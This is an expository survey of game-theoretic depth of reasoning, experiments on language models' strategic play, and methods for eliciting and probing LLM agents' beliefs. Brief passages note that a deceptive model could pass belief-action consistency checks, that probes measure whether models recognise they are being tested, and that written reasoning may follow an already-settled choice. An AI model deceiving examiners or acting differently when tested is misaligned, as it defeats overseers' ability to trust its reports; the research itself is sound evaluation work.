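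Three pairs of conjectures remain possible in the aisle. Both robots may be sure that A will go and B will wait, both may be sure of the reverse, or each may give a probability of 1/3 to the other's going. At 1/3, going and waiting are both worth 0, so a robot that knows the other's conjecture still can't tell what the other will do. Neither robot has to choose at random, because the 1/3 describes only the other robot's uncertainty.

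Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player result doesn't require common knowledge of rationality, which many theorists had thought equilibrium depended on. Three or more players need stronger conditions, partly because two of them might otherwise expect different things of the third. For this case, they assumed that the players start from the same probabilities and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Neither result explains how players come to know each other's conjectures. The robots could know them through a traffic rule, such as letting northbound robots go first, but without one they need another way to stop the regress.

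### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

A level-k model stops the regress after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 therefore assumes the others reason one step less. In the aisle, level 0 can be a robot that picks at random.

| Level | Expected chance that the other goes | Value of going | Action |
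|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Random |
| 1 | 0.5 | −5 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | Go |
| 3 | 1 | −20 | Wait |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | Go |

The actions alternate forever as the level of reasoning rises, so a robot's action doesn't reveal how deeply it reasons. An observer who sees a robot wait can't tell whether it is at level 1 or level 3, and a level-0 robot also waits half the time.

In the level-*k* model, a level-3 player expects to meet only level-2 opponents, which seems odd because imagining them requires imagining level-1 players too. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, a player at step *k* expects opponents from a mixture of all lower steps. The players' steps follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ (tau), so the weight the player gives each lower step *j* is proportional to τ^*j* / *j*!.

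With τ at 1.5, a step-2 robot thinks that 40 percent of the others are at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. It expects the other to go with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so going is worth 4 and it goes. A step-3 robot also allows for step-2 robots and puts the probability at about 0.45, so it waits. A step-4 robot puts it at 0.39 and also waits. Deeper robots all wait too, because the few players they add to the mixture hardly change the prediction. In the whole population, about 36 percent of robots go, which is close to the equilibrium probability of 1/3.

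### Interactive POMDPs and their cost

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn how deeply others reason. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions to maximize expected long-run utility. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this model to several agents. In their interactive POMDPs, an agent has beliefs about its physical surroundings and about models of the other agents, which can include those agents' own beliefs and goals.

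After each turn, robot A would take each of its models of B and:

1. Solve B's decision problem under that model to predict what B did.
2. Work out what B may have observed, and update B's beliefs in the model accordingly.
3. Raise or lower the probability of the model, depending on how well it fits A's own observations.

The designer sets a maximum depth to keep the nesting of beliefs finite. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about its physical surroundings, and an agent at level 2 models others at level 1, which model others at level 0. This resembles level-k reasoning, but the agent can consider many models of another agent and revise its beliefs about which is correct.

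The method takes a lot of computation because solving B's problem means solving A's problem as B sees it, one level down. With *M* models at each level and a depth of *l*, the work is roughly that of solving *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. Ten models at each of three levels means about 1,000 POMDPs, and even one can be too hard to solve exactly. The number of beliefs that B might hold also grows with each new observation B could have made. Programmers therefore track a sample of possible models and accept approximate answers.

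### How deeply people reason in guessing games

Rosemarie Nagel published the standard experiments on people's depth of reasoning in 1995. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, they average 50. Level 1 should then guess about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. In general, level *k* should guess 50 × (2/3)^*k*.

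The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) explain in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* how repeated elimination leads there. The target can't exceed 66.7, so guessing above 66.7 is never better than guessing 66.7. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4, and so on down to 0.

Nagel's players didn't follow this argument to its end. Their average first guess was about 37, many guesses were near 33 or 22, and nobody began with 0. Their guesses moved towards 0 over four rounds as they learned the results. Researchers usually conclude that most people take one or two steps of the argument when they first play the game.

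The estimated number of reasoning steps depends on the statistical model. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, describe people in such experiments as typically a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, with few at equilibrium. But when they fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to data from Nagel's two-thirds game, they estimated an average of 0 steps, with a confidence interval reaching 1.09. When the target was half the average, the estimate was 1.08, with an interval from 0 to 2.14. These data therefore give an imprecise baseline for comparing people with machines.

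### Estimating depth from language models' choices

Kader and Lee gave the two-thirds game to six language models, 100 times each. Three were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1 averaged an estimated 4.42 steps of reasoning and Claude 4 Sonnet 4.00, while the other models ranged from 0.86 for Gemini 1.5 to 2.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kader and Lee then changed the target to four-thirds of the average, which makes the reasoning lead up to 100 instead of down to 0. Five of the six models fell to 0 steps and o1 fell to 0.95. The two versions require almost the same logic, but most published work covers the downward one, so Kader and Lee suspect that the models had learned that version from their training data.

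The ranking also changed in a second game, the money-request game, in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. People mostly reasoned at levels 2 and 3, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched them. o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet often chose at random or at level 0.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models on 13 games and also found that depth of reasoning varied with the game. They estimated o1's depth at 4.7 steps in a basic competitive game but 0.14 in a basic mixed-motive game. DeepSeek-R1's estimated depth was 0.08 in the competitive game but 3.55 in a cooperative one. In one game that other researchers had given to people, six models had higher estimates than the human players. Longer written reasoning wasn't associated with better choices.

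But a high estimate may not mean that the model reasoned about the other player's thinking. In nearly every piece of o1's reasoning that Jia and colleagues extracted, o1 compared worst cases, as maximin does, instead of predicting the other player's choice. This happens to suit competitive games, so the statistical model estimates almost five steps for o1. Jia and colleagues' example of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as earlier. Every level above 0 defects in that game, so the estimate mainly reflects how consistently a model defects.

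### A test that gives each depth its own action

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, address the ambiguity seen in the aisle. They call a game distinguishable up to depth *K* if no two levels from 0 to *K* choose the same action. This requires at least *K* + 1 actions, though having that many doesn't guarantee it. Their example is a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning. If a level-0 player claims seven of ten identical items, level 1 should claim the remaining three, and level 2 should claim seven again, which makes it indistinguishable from level 0.

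Zhang and Sarkar adapted three existing games to meet the condition and designed a new one, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player earns the number they pick, plus a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbor's number and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbor's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player picks 17, a level-2 player picks 14 and a level-3 player picks 11.

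The pattern of subtracting 3 ends at level 4. If both neighbors pick 11, picking 8 earns 18, picking 20 earns 20 and picking 18 earns 21, so the best response is 18. The sequence from level 0 to level 9 is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A model that only subtracts 3 will wrongly answer 8 at level 4. The other three games can't be used to detect this shortcut, because their sequences change by a constant amount at nearly every step.

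Zhang and Sarkar tested four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct depth ran from 1 to 10. In one condition, they described the opponent's depth in words. In the other, they gave the model a tool for looking up 30 of the opponent's past actions, without mentioning levels. They generated these actions with a softmax rule at three noise settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model was told the depth, followed by the percentage when it could look up the least noisy actions.

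| Model | Modified money request | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When told the opponent's depth, three of the models were mostly right, even in the ring. Sonnet was right only about half the time, but at least 91 percent of its answers in each game were within one level of the target. In its written reasoning, it computed each best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps. It began falling one level short beyond depth 4, where Zhang and Sarkar also switched from describing the opponent in everyday language to naming its level, so the wording may have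 contributed.

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply and unevenly when models must infer the depth from past play. The table supports this for three of the games in most cases, but not for the modified money-request game, where two models scored about the same either way and Sonnet improved from 49 to 81 percent. Sonnet also improved in the ring game. Replying to a number in the record may have been easier for it than counting levels.

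The scoring may explain much of the fall in the auction and the demand game. The records are noisy, but Zhang and Sarkar scored an answer as correct only if it was the best reply to the opponent's noise-free action. In the auction, both players pay their bids, which run from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. By Zhang and Sarkar's formula, a level-1 opponent in the least noisy records bids 1 about 67 percent of the time and 2 about 22 percent. A bid of 2 is scored as correct and earns 7.4 on average against this opponent. A bid of 3 earns 8.1 but is scored as one level too deep. Between 77.5 and 89.5 percent of the models' auction answers were within one level of the target, which fits this explanation.

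In the demand game, players claim shares of 20, and when the claims are incompatible, the smaller claimant still gets 80 percent of its claim. Against a level-1 opponent, the answer scored as correct, 18, earns about 5.9, while 15 earns about 10.5. The models' most obvious mistake was choosing 70, the level-0 action, in 64 of 80 trials at depth 10 in the modified money-request game. Even this may have been reasonable, because against an opponent who plays as in the record, 70 earns 70, while 50, the answer scored as correct, earns about 68.3 on average. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models misread their opponents.

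Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether a model's reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. The share of trials with such reasoning ranged from 6 percent for Sonnet to 65.7 percent for DeepSeek. All four models were more accurate in these trials. Sonnet, for example, scored 40.3 percent in them and 19.3 percent in the rest. This doesn't prove that the reasoning helped, since it may be more common in the easier games.

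### Choosing how deep to reason

Reasoning to depth 9 is useful only against an opponent who reasons to depth 8. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli separated the ability to reason deeply from the choice to do so. They first told eight models how deeply their opponents reasoned. The games were the guessing game, the money-request game and a new game presented only as a table of payoffs for six unlabeled actions per player. Most of the models could find the best response at quite deep levels, and reasoning models did better than the others. Many of the errors in the guessing game were arithmetic mistakes.

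When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli let the models decide how deep to reason in the guessing game, most stopped at level 3 or 4. In 37 percent of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and 21 percent with OpenAI's o3, the model first went deeper and then returned to a lower level. Against humans, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 in thinking mode all played most often at level 2. Against an unspecified language model, DeepSeek-R1 usually moved to level 3 and Claude to level 4, while o3 usually went straight to the equilibrium. All eight models usually chose the equilibrium when told they were playing themselves. Some reasoned that a language model trained on human data would play one level above people, so they should go higher still.

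People also seem to expect deeper reasoning from language models. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Of the eleven who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

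The students always played against people first, so some of the change may have come from practice. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that began with this version of the game, the average difference fell to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50. The students who chose 0 had greatly overestimated the models but still won. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. Against ten players guessing 50, a guess of 0 would have lost, because the target would have been 30.3, which is closer to 50.

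In the aisle, reasoning one step too deeply always costs something:

| B's level | B's action | Result for A one level above B | Result for A two levels above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | Goes and gains 10 | Waits and gets 0 |
| 2 | Go | Waits and gets 0 | Goes and loses 20 |

When A reasons two levels above B, it expects B to reason more deeply than B does. A loses 10 by taking this extra step against a level-1 robot and 20 against a level-2 robot. Reasoning at the same level as B is no better, because two level-1 robots both wait and two level-2 robots collide.

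Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found the same problem in agents built from language models. Two agents coordinated worse when they reasoned about each other to mismatched depths, and too much reasoning could do harm as well as too little. The researchers designed an agent that estimates its partner's depth from earlier interactions and uses the estimate to predict the partner's next action. They tested it on a repeated game with a payoff table, two navigation tasks on a grid, and a task based on the cooking game Overcooked.

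An agent that always reasons at the same level can't adapt like this. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that language models keep one level throughout a repeated game. In Kader and Lee's ten-round version of the two-thirds game, all six models' guesses fell over the rounds, and most came close to 0. These results don't rule out a fixed level, because a player who reasons only one step each round, always guessing two-thirds of the last average, will also make guesses that fall towards 0.

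## Eliciting the beliefs of a language model agent

When a language model controls one of the robots in the aisle, an examiner has to measure what the model expects the other robot to do separately from the model's own action. The examiner can ask the model what it expects, look for the expectation in the reasoning the model writes before acting, or train a classifier to infer it from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes from its input. These methods can give different results for the same decision, so the examiner must first decide what counts as the model's belief.

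### What to count as a belief

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs to measure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many matters. A model might likewise keep track of which statements are true because that helps it predict text. They think this is possible but unproven.

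Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that the probability a model states when asked may be just another piece of text, unconnected to anything else the model does. A model might answer "20 percent" because such numbers are common in similar passages, while something else determines its choice. They therefore collect probabilities and decisions for the same cases and check whether an agent that held those beliefs could have made those decisions. A model that passes this check may still not hold the beliefs, and a model skilled at deception could also pass.

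Bryan Wilder, a co-author of the paper, argues in a separate essay, much as Dennett did, that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if it makes the system's behavior predictable. But any behavior fits some strange enough combination of beliefs and desires, so the examiner needs a standard for what a rational agent would believe given the same information. Wilder leaves open whether the beliefs belong to the model itself, the model with particular instructions, or the model with a whole conversation history. The same model may make different predictions when told to play a cautious driver than when told to play a reckless one, so an examiner who compares a belief with an action should keep the instructions and history the same for both.

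*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses a more definite definition from game theory, in which a belief is a probability distribution over a game's hidden variables that is sufficient for choosing the best action. In the aisle example, the belief is *p*, the probability that the other robot will go. The experimenter controls the other robot, so they can easily check whether *p* is accurate. One can object that having information is not the same as believing it, since a library contains the answers to many questions but has no beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues accept that beliefs in their sense need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense. They want to know whether a model could have played better with the information inside it, and they can find out without settling the philosophical question.

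Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher standard. They propose four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent, works for combinations of statements, and stays the same when somebody rewords a statement.
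- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

The argument for requiring accuracy is that beliefs are supposed to explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do this best. One might require only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on falsehoods could reasonably believe them, but reasonableness is much harder to test. The weakness of accuracy as a standard is that it must be tested on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined classifiers that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to recognize true statements. The training statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts,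 the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

An examiner can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the truth. For example, the probabilities that the other robot will go and that it will wait should add up to 1, whichever it does. But coherence alone can't identify a model's beliefs, because other things the model might represent, such as what most Westerners believe, are also coherent.

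Uniformity would let an examiner train a decoder on known facts and use it where nobody knows the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they require it for convenience, because a model could track the truth in a different way for each subject. Some evidence suggests that models do. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's activations for positive and negative statements about cities.

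A model's stated probabilities are open to doubt, so the criterion for whether it holds a belief is whether it uses that belief in its decisions. An examiner can test this by altering the suspected belief. For example, one could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. It is hard to know what change to expect, because that also depends on the model's aims. True beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker, even though they say different things. The expected change is clearer in the aisle example, where raising the robot's estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 should make it wait if its aim is to score points.

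### Asking the model

The simplest way to elicit a belief is to describe the situation and ask the model how likely the other robot is to go. The answer is the model's reported belief. The question should name one event that will clearly either happen or not, and ask for a number, since "probably" could mean 0.55 or 0.95. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, told models to reply only with a number between 0 and 1 and said they wanted the model's subjective evaluation. They asked, for instance, how likely rain was on a randomly selected day in England in 2025.

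They also asked about related events separately to check the answers for coherence. For any events A and B, P(A) + P(B and not A) should equal P(A or B). The answers of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 often broke such rules, and in much the same pattern as people's answers do. Larger models did better but were still not fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models' answers are pulled towards 0.5, as if each model had looked at a small sample of cases and combined it with a prior centered on 0.5. On this account, the average report is:

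report = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Here θ is the underlying probability, N is the sample size, and β is the strength of the prior. With N at 8 and β at 1, an underlying probability of 0.3 produces an average report of 0.34. In the aisle example, these are on opposite sides of 1/3, so an agent that correctly goes because its underlying estimate is 0.3 would report 0.34 and seem to have acted against its belief. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their data also fit a rival account based on random noise. The models they tested date from 2023, so the error may be larger or smaller today.

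The models also gave different answers when Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, especially when the answers were near 0.5. The examiner should therefore ask several times and record both the average and the spread. The examiner should also vary the wording. Feng and colleagues describe studies in which models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma depended on how the instructions were phrased.

The examiner can offer choices instead of asking for a number. If a clear passage gains 10 and a collision loses *L*, the robot should go when *p* is below 10 / (10 + *L*). A robot that goes when *L* is 20 but waits when *L* is 90 behaves as if *p* were between 0.1 and 1/3. The model doesn't have to state its belief as a number, but the method assumes that the model values the points as stated. The method is also circular if the aim is to find out whether the model acts on its beliefs, because a belief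 inferred from the robot's actions will tend to fit those actions. That test needs a measure of belief that doesn't come from the decisions being tested.

Asking an agent directly about its beliefs can interfere with its decision. Yamin and colleagues cite Rachel Croson's work from 2000 and a 2010 study by Mariana Blanco and colleagues as evidence that eliciting people's beliefs can affect their later actions. Somebody who has to predict what the other player will do may think about it for the first time. Paying for forecasts can also lead to hedging. A player who is paid for both the game and the forecast might decide to go at the crossing, then overstate the chance of a collision so that the forecast earns money if the players collide.

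With a language model, the examiner can avoid this contamination by starting two conversations with the same description, then asking only for the belief in one and only for the action in the other. Yamin and colleagues used this method.

But if the model reasons before it answers, it may reach different conclusions in the two conversations. Suppose that in six runs out of ten the model concludes that *p* is 0.1 and goes, and in the other four it concludes that *p* is 0.8 and waits. Each action fits the belief in its own run, but the average reported belief is 0.38, which makes the six decisions to go look like mistakes. The examiner can reduce this problem by letting the model reason once, copying the conversation at that point, and asking for the belief in one copy and the action in the other.

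### Scoring the answers

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a number once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score. In the version Herrmann and Levinstein give, a forecaster who announces probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't.

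Suppose the aisle robot believes there is a 0.2 probability that the other robot will go. The table gives its expected payment for different reports. The last column uses a simpler rule that pays the probability the forecaster reported for the outcome that occurred.

| Reported probability that the other goes | Expected Brier payment | Expected payment under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
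| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Under the Brier rule, the robot does best by reporting 0.2, but under the simpler rule it does best by claiming to be certain that the other will wait.

This incentive works only on a forecaster who wants the payment. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive money, and might not care about money even if it could. Yamin and colleagues add that one can't credibly offer a model incentives in a simulation. A developer could use the score as a reward in training, but training changes the model and so may change the belief the examiner wanted to measure.

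Mentioning a proper score can still help to check whether reports are stable. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, with and without a statement that the answer would be judged by its squared error. Adding the statement changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's answers much more. The stability of the first two models' answers is reassuring, though a model that ignored the statement would give equally stable answers.

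Examiners can also use the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the reported probabilities, to measure accuracy without any payment. A related measure is calibration. When a calibrated agent reports 20 percent, the event happens 20 percent of the time. Suppose a model meets the assertive and cautious robots, which go 80 and 20 percent of the time, equally often. A model that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that recognizes each type and reports 0.8 or 0.2. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.16, so the score can distinguish between models that are equally well calibrated.

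Neither measure shows that a report is sincere. An agent can sincerely report a badly calibrated belief, and it can also report accurate probabilities that play no part in its decisions.

### Reading the reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may contain a prediction. The examiner can have a judge extract it, either a person or another language model. The judge should be blinded, which means that the judge doesn't know what the agent did or how the meeting ended. Otherwise, a judge who knows that the robot went may take a vague remark such as "it usually gives way here" as a confident prediction, and the belief will seem to match the action. The procedure has four steps:

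1. Save the reasoning and remove the final action and the result.
2. Ask the judge for the predicted action or probability, and for the passage that supports it. The judge may answer that the text contains no prediction.
3. Have a second judge do the same independently.
4. Report how often the judges agree and how often they find no prediction.

Blinding is rarely complete, because the intended action often appears in the reasoning. Cutting the text before the first mention of the action hides it, but also removes any later change of mind. Turning words into numbers also introduces error. "It will probably wait" could mean that *p* is 0.2 or 0.4, and the robot should go in one case and wait in the other.

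Even a perfect extraction measures only what the model wrote, which may not reflect the computation behind its action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having gpt-oss-20b, an open model, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately, which showed the move it preferred at that point. That preference typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify where the model first committed to a move in writing. In nearly all of them, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

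The later text may therefore justify a choice that the model has in effect already made. But the text may still affect the choice. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with text from a different decision, the model's forced choices tended to follow the new text. So a prediction in the text may guide the action, but the examiner can't assume that it does. A prediction that first appears near the end may have come after the choice.

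### Decoding beliefs with a probe

A probe is a separate, usually simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Its output is the decoded belief. To build one for the aisle, the examiner would run the model through many meetings in which the other robot's type is known to the examiner but hidden from the model. At each meeting, the examiner would record the activations just before the model chose, as a list of numbers *x*. The probe then estimates the probability that the other robot is assertive as:

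P(assertive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the estimates fit the known types as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did something similar with short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement, such as "The pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the activations of Mistral-7B. They trained two probes for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it.

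Probes could decode the facts accurately from many heads, but for most heads the probe for Noor's belief did no better than guessing. A head that carries only the facts would give this result, because Noor's belief matches the facts in one version and contradicts them in the other. But for a group of heads in the middle layers, the probes identified Noor's belief with over 80 percent accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by shifting its activations in the direction that the probes associated with a false statement that the character believes. They then asked the model about the characters' beliefs in new stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the shift.

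| Model | Character's belief true | Character's belief false | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |

Random pushes made almost no difference, so these directions affect the answers. But the push favors the answer that is right in false-belief stories, so a gain on those stories alone could come from a general bias towards that answer. The last column is a better test because such a bias would help with one version and hurt with the other. Mistral improved greatly on this test, but DeepSeek hardly improved. The direction found with belief questions also helped Mistral a little in predicting what a character would do, raising the share of stories with both versions correct from 26 to 33 percent.

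Zhu and colleagues treated the probe for the facts as a measure of the model's own belief, and the other probe as a measure of its belief about the character. But they took their labels for the model's own belief from the story, which assumes that the model believed whatever was true in it. The models were also only reading about characters, not choosing actions whose results depended on those characters.

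Later researchers tried other models. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that representations of belief were better and more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the representations of other people's beliefs more than those of the facts. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images or video as well as text, and reports that probes on attention heads could distinguish between beliefs from several perspectives in these models too.

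### Checking what the probe has found

Sobotka and colleagues probed models that were choosing actions themselves. In one task, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent with a fixed but hidden strategy. The prompt contained the payoffs and every earlier action. The researchers took the activations at the last token before the model's choice, because any information that affects the choice has to be present there. They trained the probe on one group of games, chose its settings on a second, and tested it on a third.

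The examiner has to keep the training and test situations separate, because a probe can succeed by memorizing any situation that appears in both. Okcu and colleagues therefore split their grid data by situation instead of by individual move, so that no test situation had appeared in training. Even then, a high score may mean little. Before the model began reasoning, their probes were always right about whether it had the key, but the prompt had just given that information.

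A more serious worry is that the probe may be making the inference instead of the model. If the prompt lists the other robot's past actions, the activations will probably contain that list, and a probe can estimate *p* by counting the times the other robot went. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of simple predictor on the information in the prompt. This predictor was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past actions. But it performed near chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, neither of which is a weighted sum of the information in the prompt. The model must therefore have done part of the inference in those two cases.

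The aisle examiner can choose a hidden variable that a simple probe could not compute from the robot's actions alone. Suppose one type of robot always repeats its last action and another always switches. The robot is a repeater if its first two actions match and a switcher if they differ. No weighted sum of the two actions separates these cases, so a simple probe that can tell the types apart must be using something the network computed. That computation may not be a result of training, because a network with random weights also transforms its input in complicated ways, so the examiner should run the same probe on an untrained copy.

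*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes another control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label and also trains the probe on those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. In the aisle, the examiner could give random labels to the other robots' names. If the probe learned these almost as well as the robots' types, it might be memorizing names. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that this control is unnecessary when a task offers nothing of that kind to memorize, and notes that other researchers have questioned its validity.

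The wording of the prompts can matter as much as the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied how researchers measure whether models can tell they are being tested. Researchers find a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts that sound like ordinary use from those on prompts that announce a test. Noël built 36 such directions for each model, changing only the wording around identical tasks. Depending on the wording, awareness of being tested seemed to rise steeply with model size, fall steeply, or stay the same. Adding more wordings made comparisons between models more reliable, while adding more test items barely helped. Researchers use the same technique to look for truthfulness, although Noël did not study beliefs about other agents and derived his directions from averages instead of trained classifiers. Anyone probing for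 beliefs should therefore use several wordings. Sobotka and colleagues varied the action labels, the order of the prompt and the story around the game, and their results held.

None of these controls solves the problem that the probe is trained on the true values. Suppose a model always underestimates *p* by 0.2. The probe will learn to add 0.2, and the decoded belief will look accurate although the model's estimate is wrong. This may be one reason decoded beliefs are often more accurate than reported ones. Yamin and colleagues similarly warn that labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief. Sobotka and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a decoded belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can recover when the model acts. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the examiner would still have to show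 that the model uses this information.

### Comparing the methods

A probe requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use one on most commercial models. An examiner with full access can apply several methods to the same decision, which is worthwhile because the methods tend to fail in different ways.

| Method | Access needed | What it measures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability | Prompts and answers | The belief the model states | The answer depends on wording, is too close to 0.5, or has no connection to the decision |
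| Offering choices | Prompts and answers | The belief that would explain the choices | The model values the outcomes differently from the stated points |
| Reading the reasoning | The full text written before the action | The prediction the model wrote down | The text is vague, or the model wrote it after its choice had settled |
| Training a probe | Activations, and cases with known hidden variables | Information about the hidden variable inside the model | The probe makes the inference itself, corrects the model's mistakes, or finds information the model doesn't use |

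## Testing whether a language model agent acts on its beliefs

After measuring what a language model agent expects another agent to do, an examiner can check whether the first agent's action is a best response to that expectation. Economists first ran this check on people. They paid players for their results and for accurate forecasts of their opponents' moves, then compared each player's forecasts with that player's own moves. People don't always act on their stated beliefs either, so the human results are a useful standard of comparison.

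### How often people act on their stated beliefs

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a two-move game 60 times against the same opponent. Before each move, the students wrote down how likely the opponent was to choose green or red, and a proper scoring rule set their payment for the forecast. One of the two players had these payoffs:

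| This player's move | The other plays green | The other plays red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6 | 3 |
| Red | 3 | 5 |

This player should choose green whenever the opponent's chance of choosing green is above 0.4. The students made the best response to their stated beliefs almost 75 percent of the time, compared with half the time for random moves. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated what each student would have believed if they had counted the opponent's past moves, as in fictitious play, or expected the opponent to repeat the last move. The students' moves were best responses to those beliefs only about 55 percent of the time. An examiner therefore can't simply calculate an agent's beliefs from what the agent has seen.

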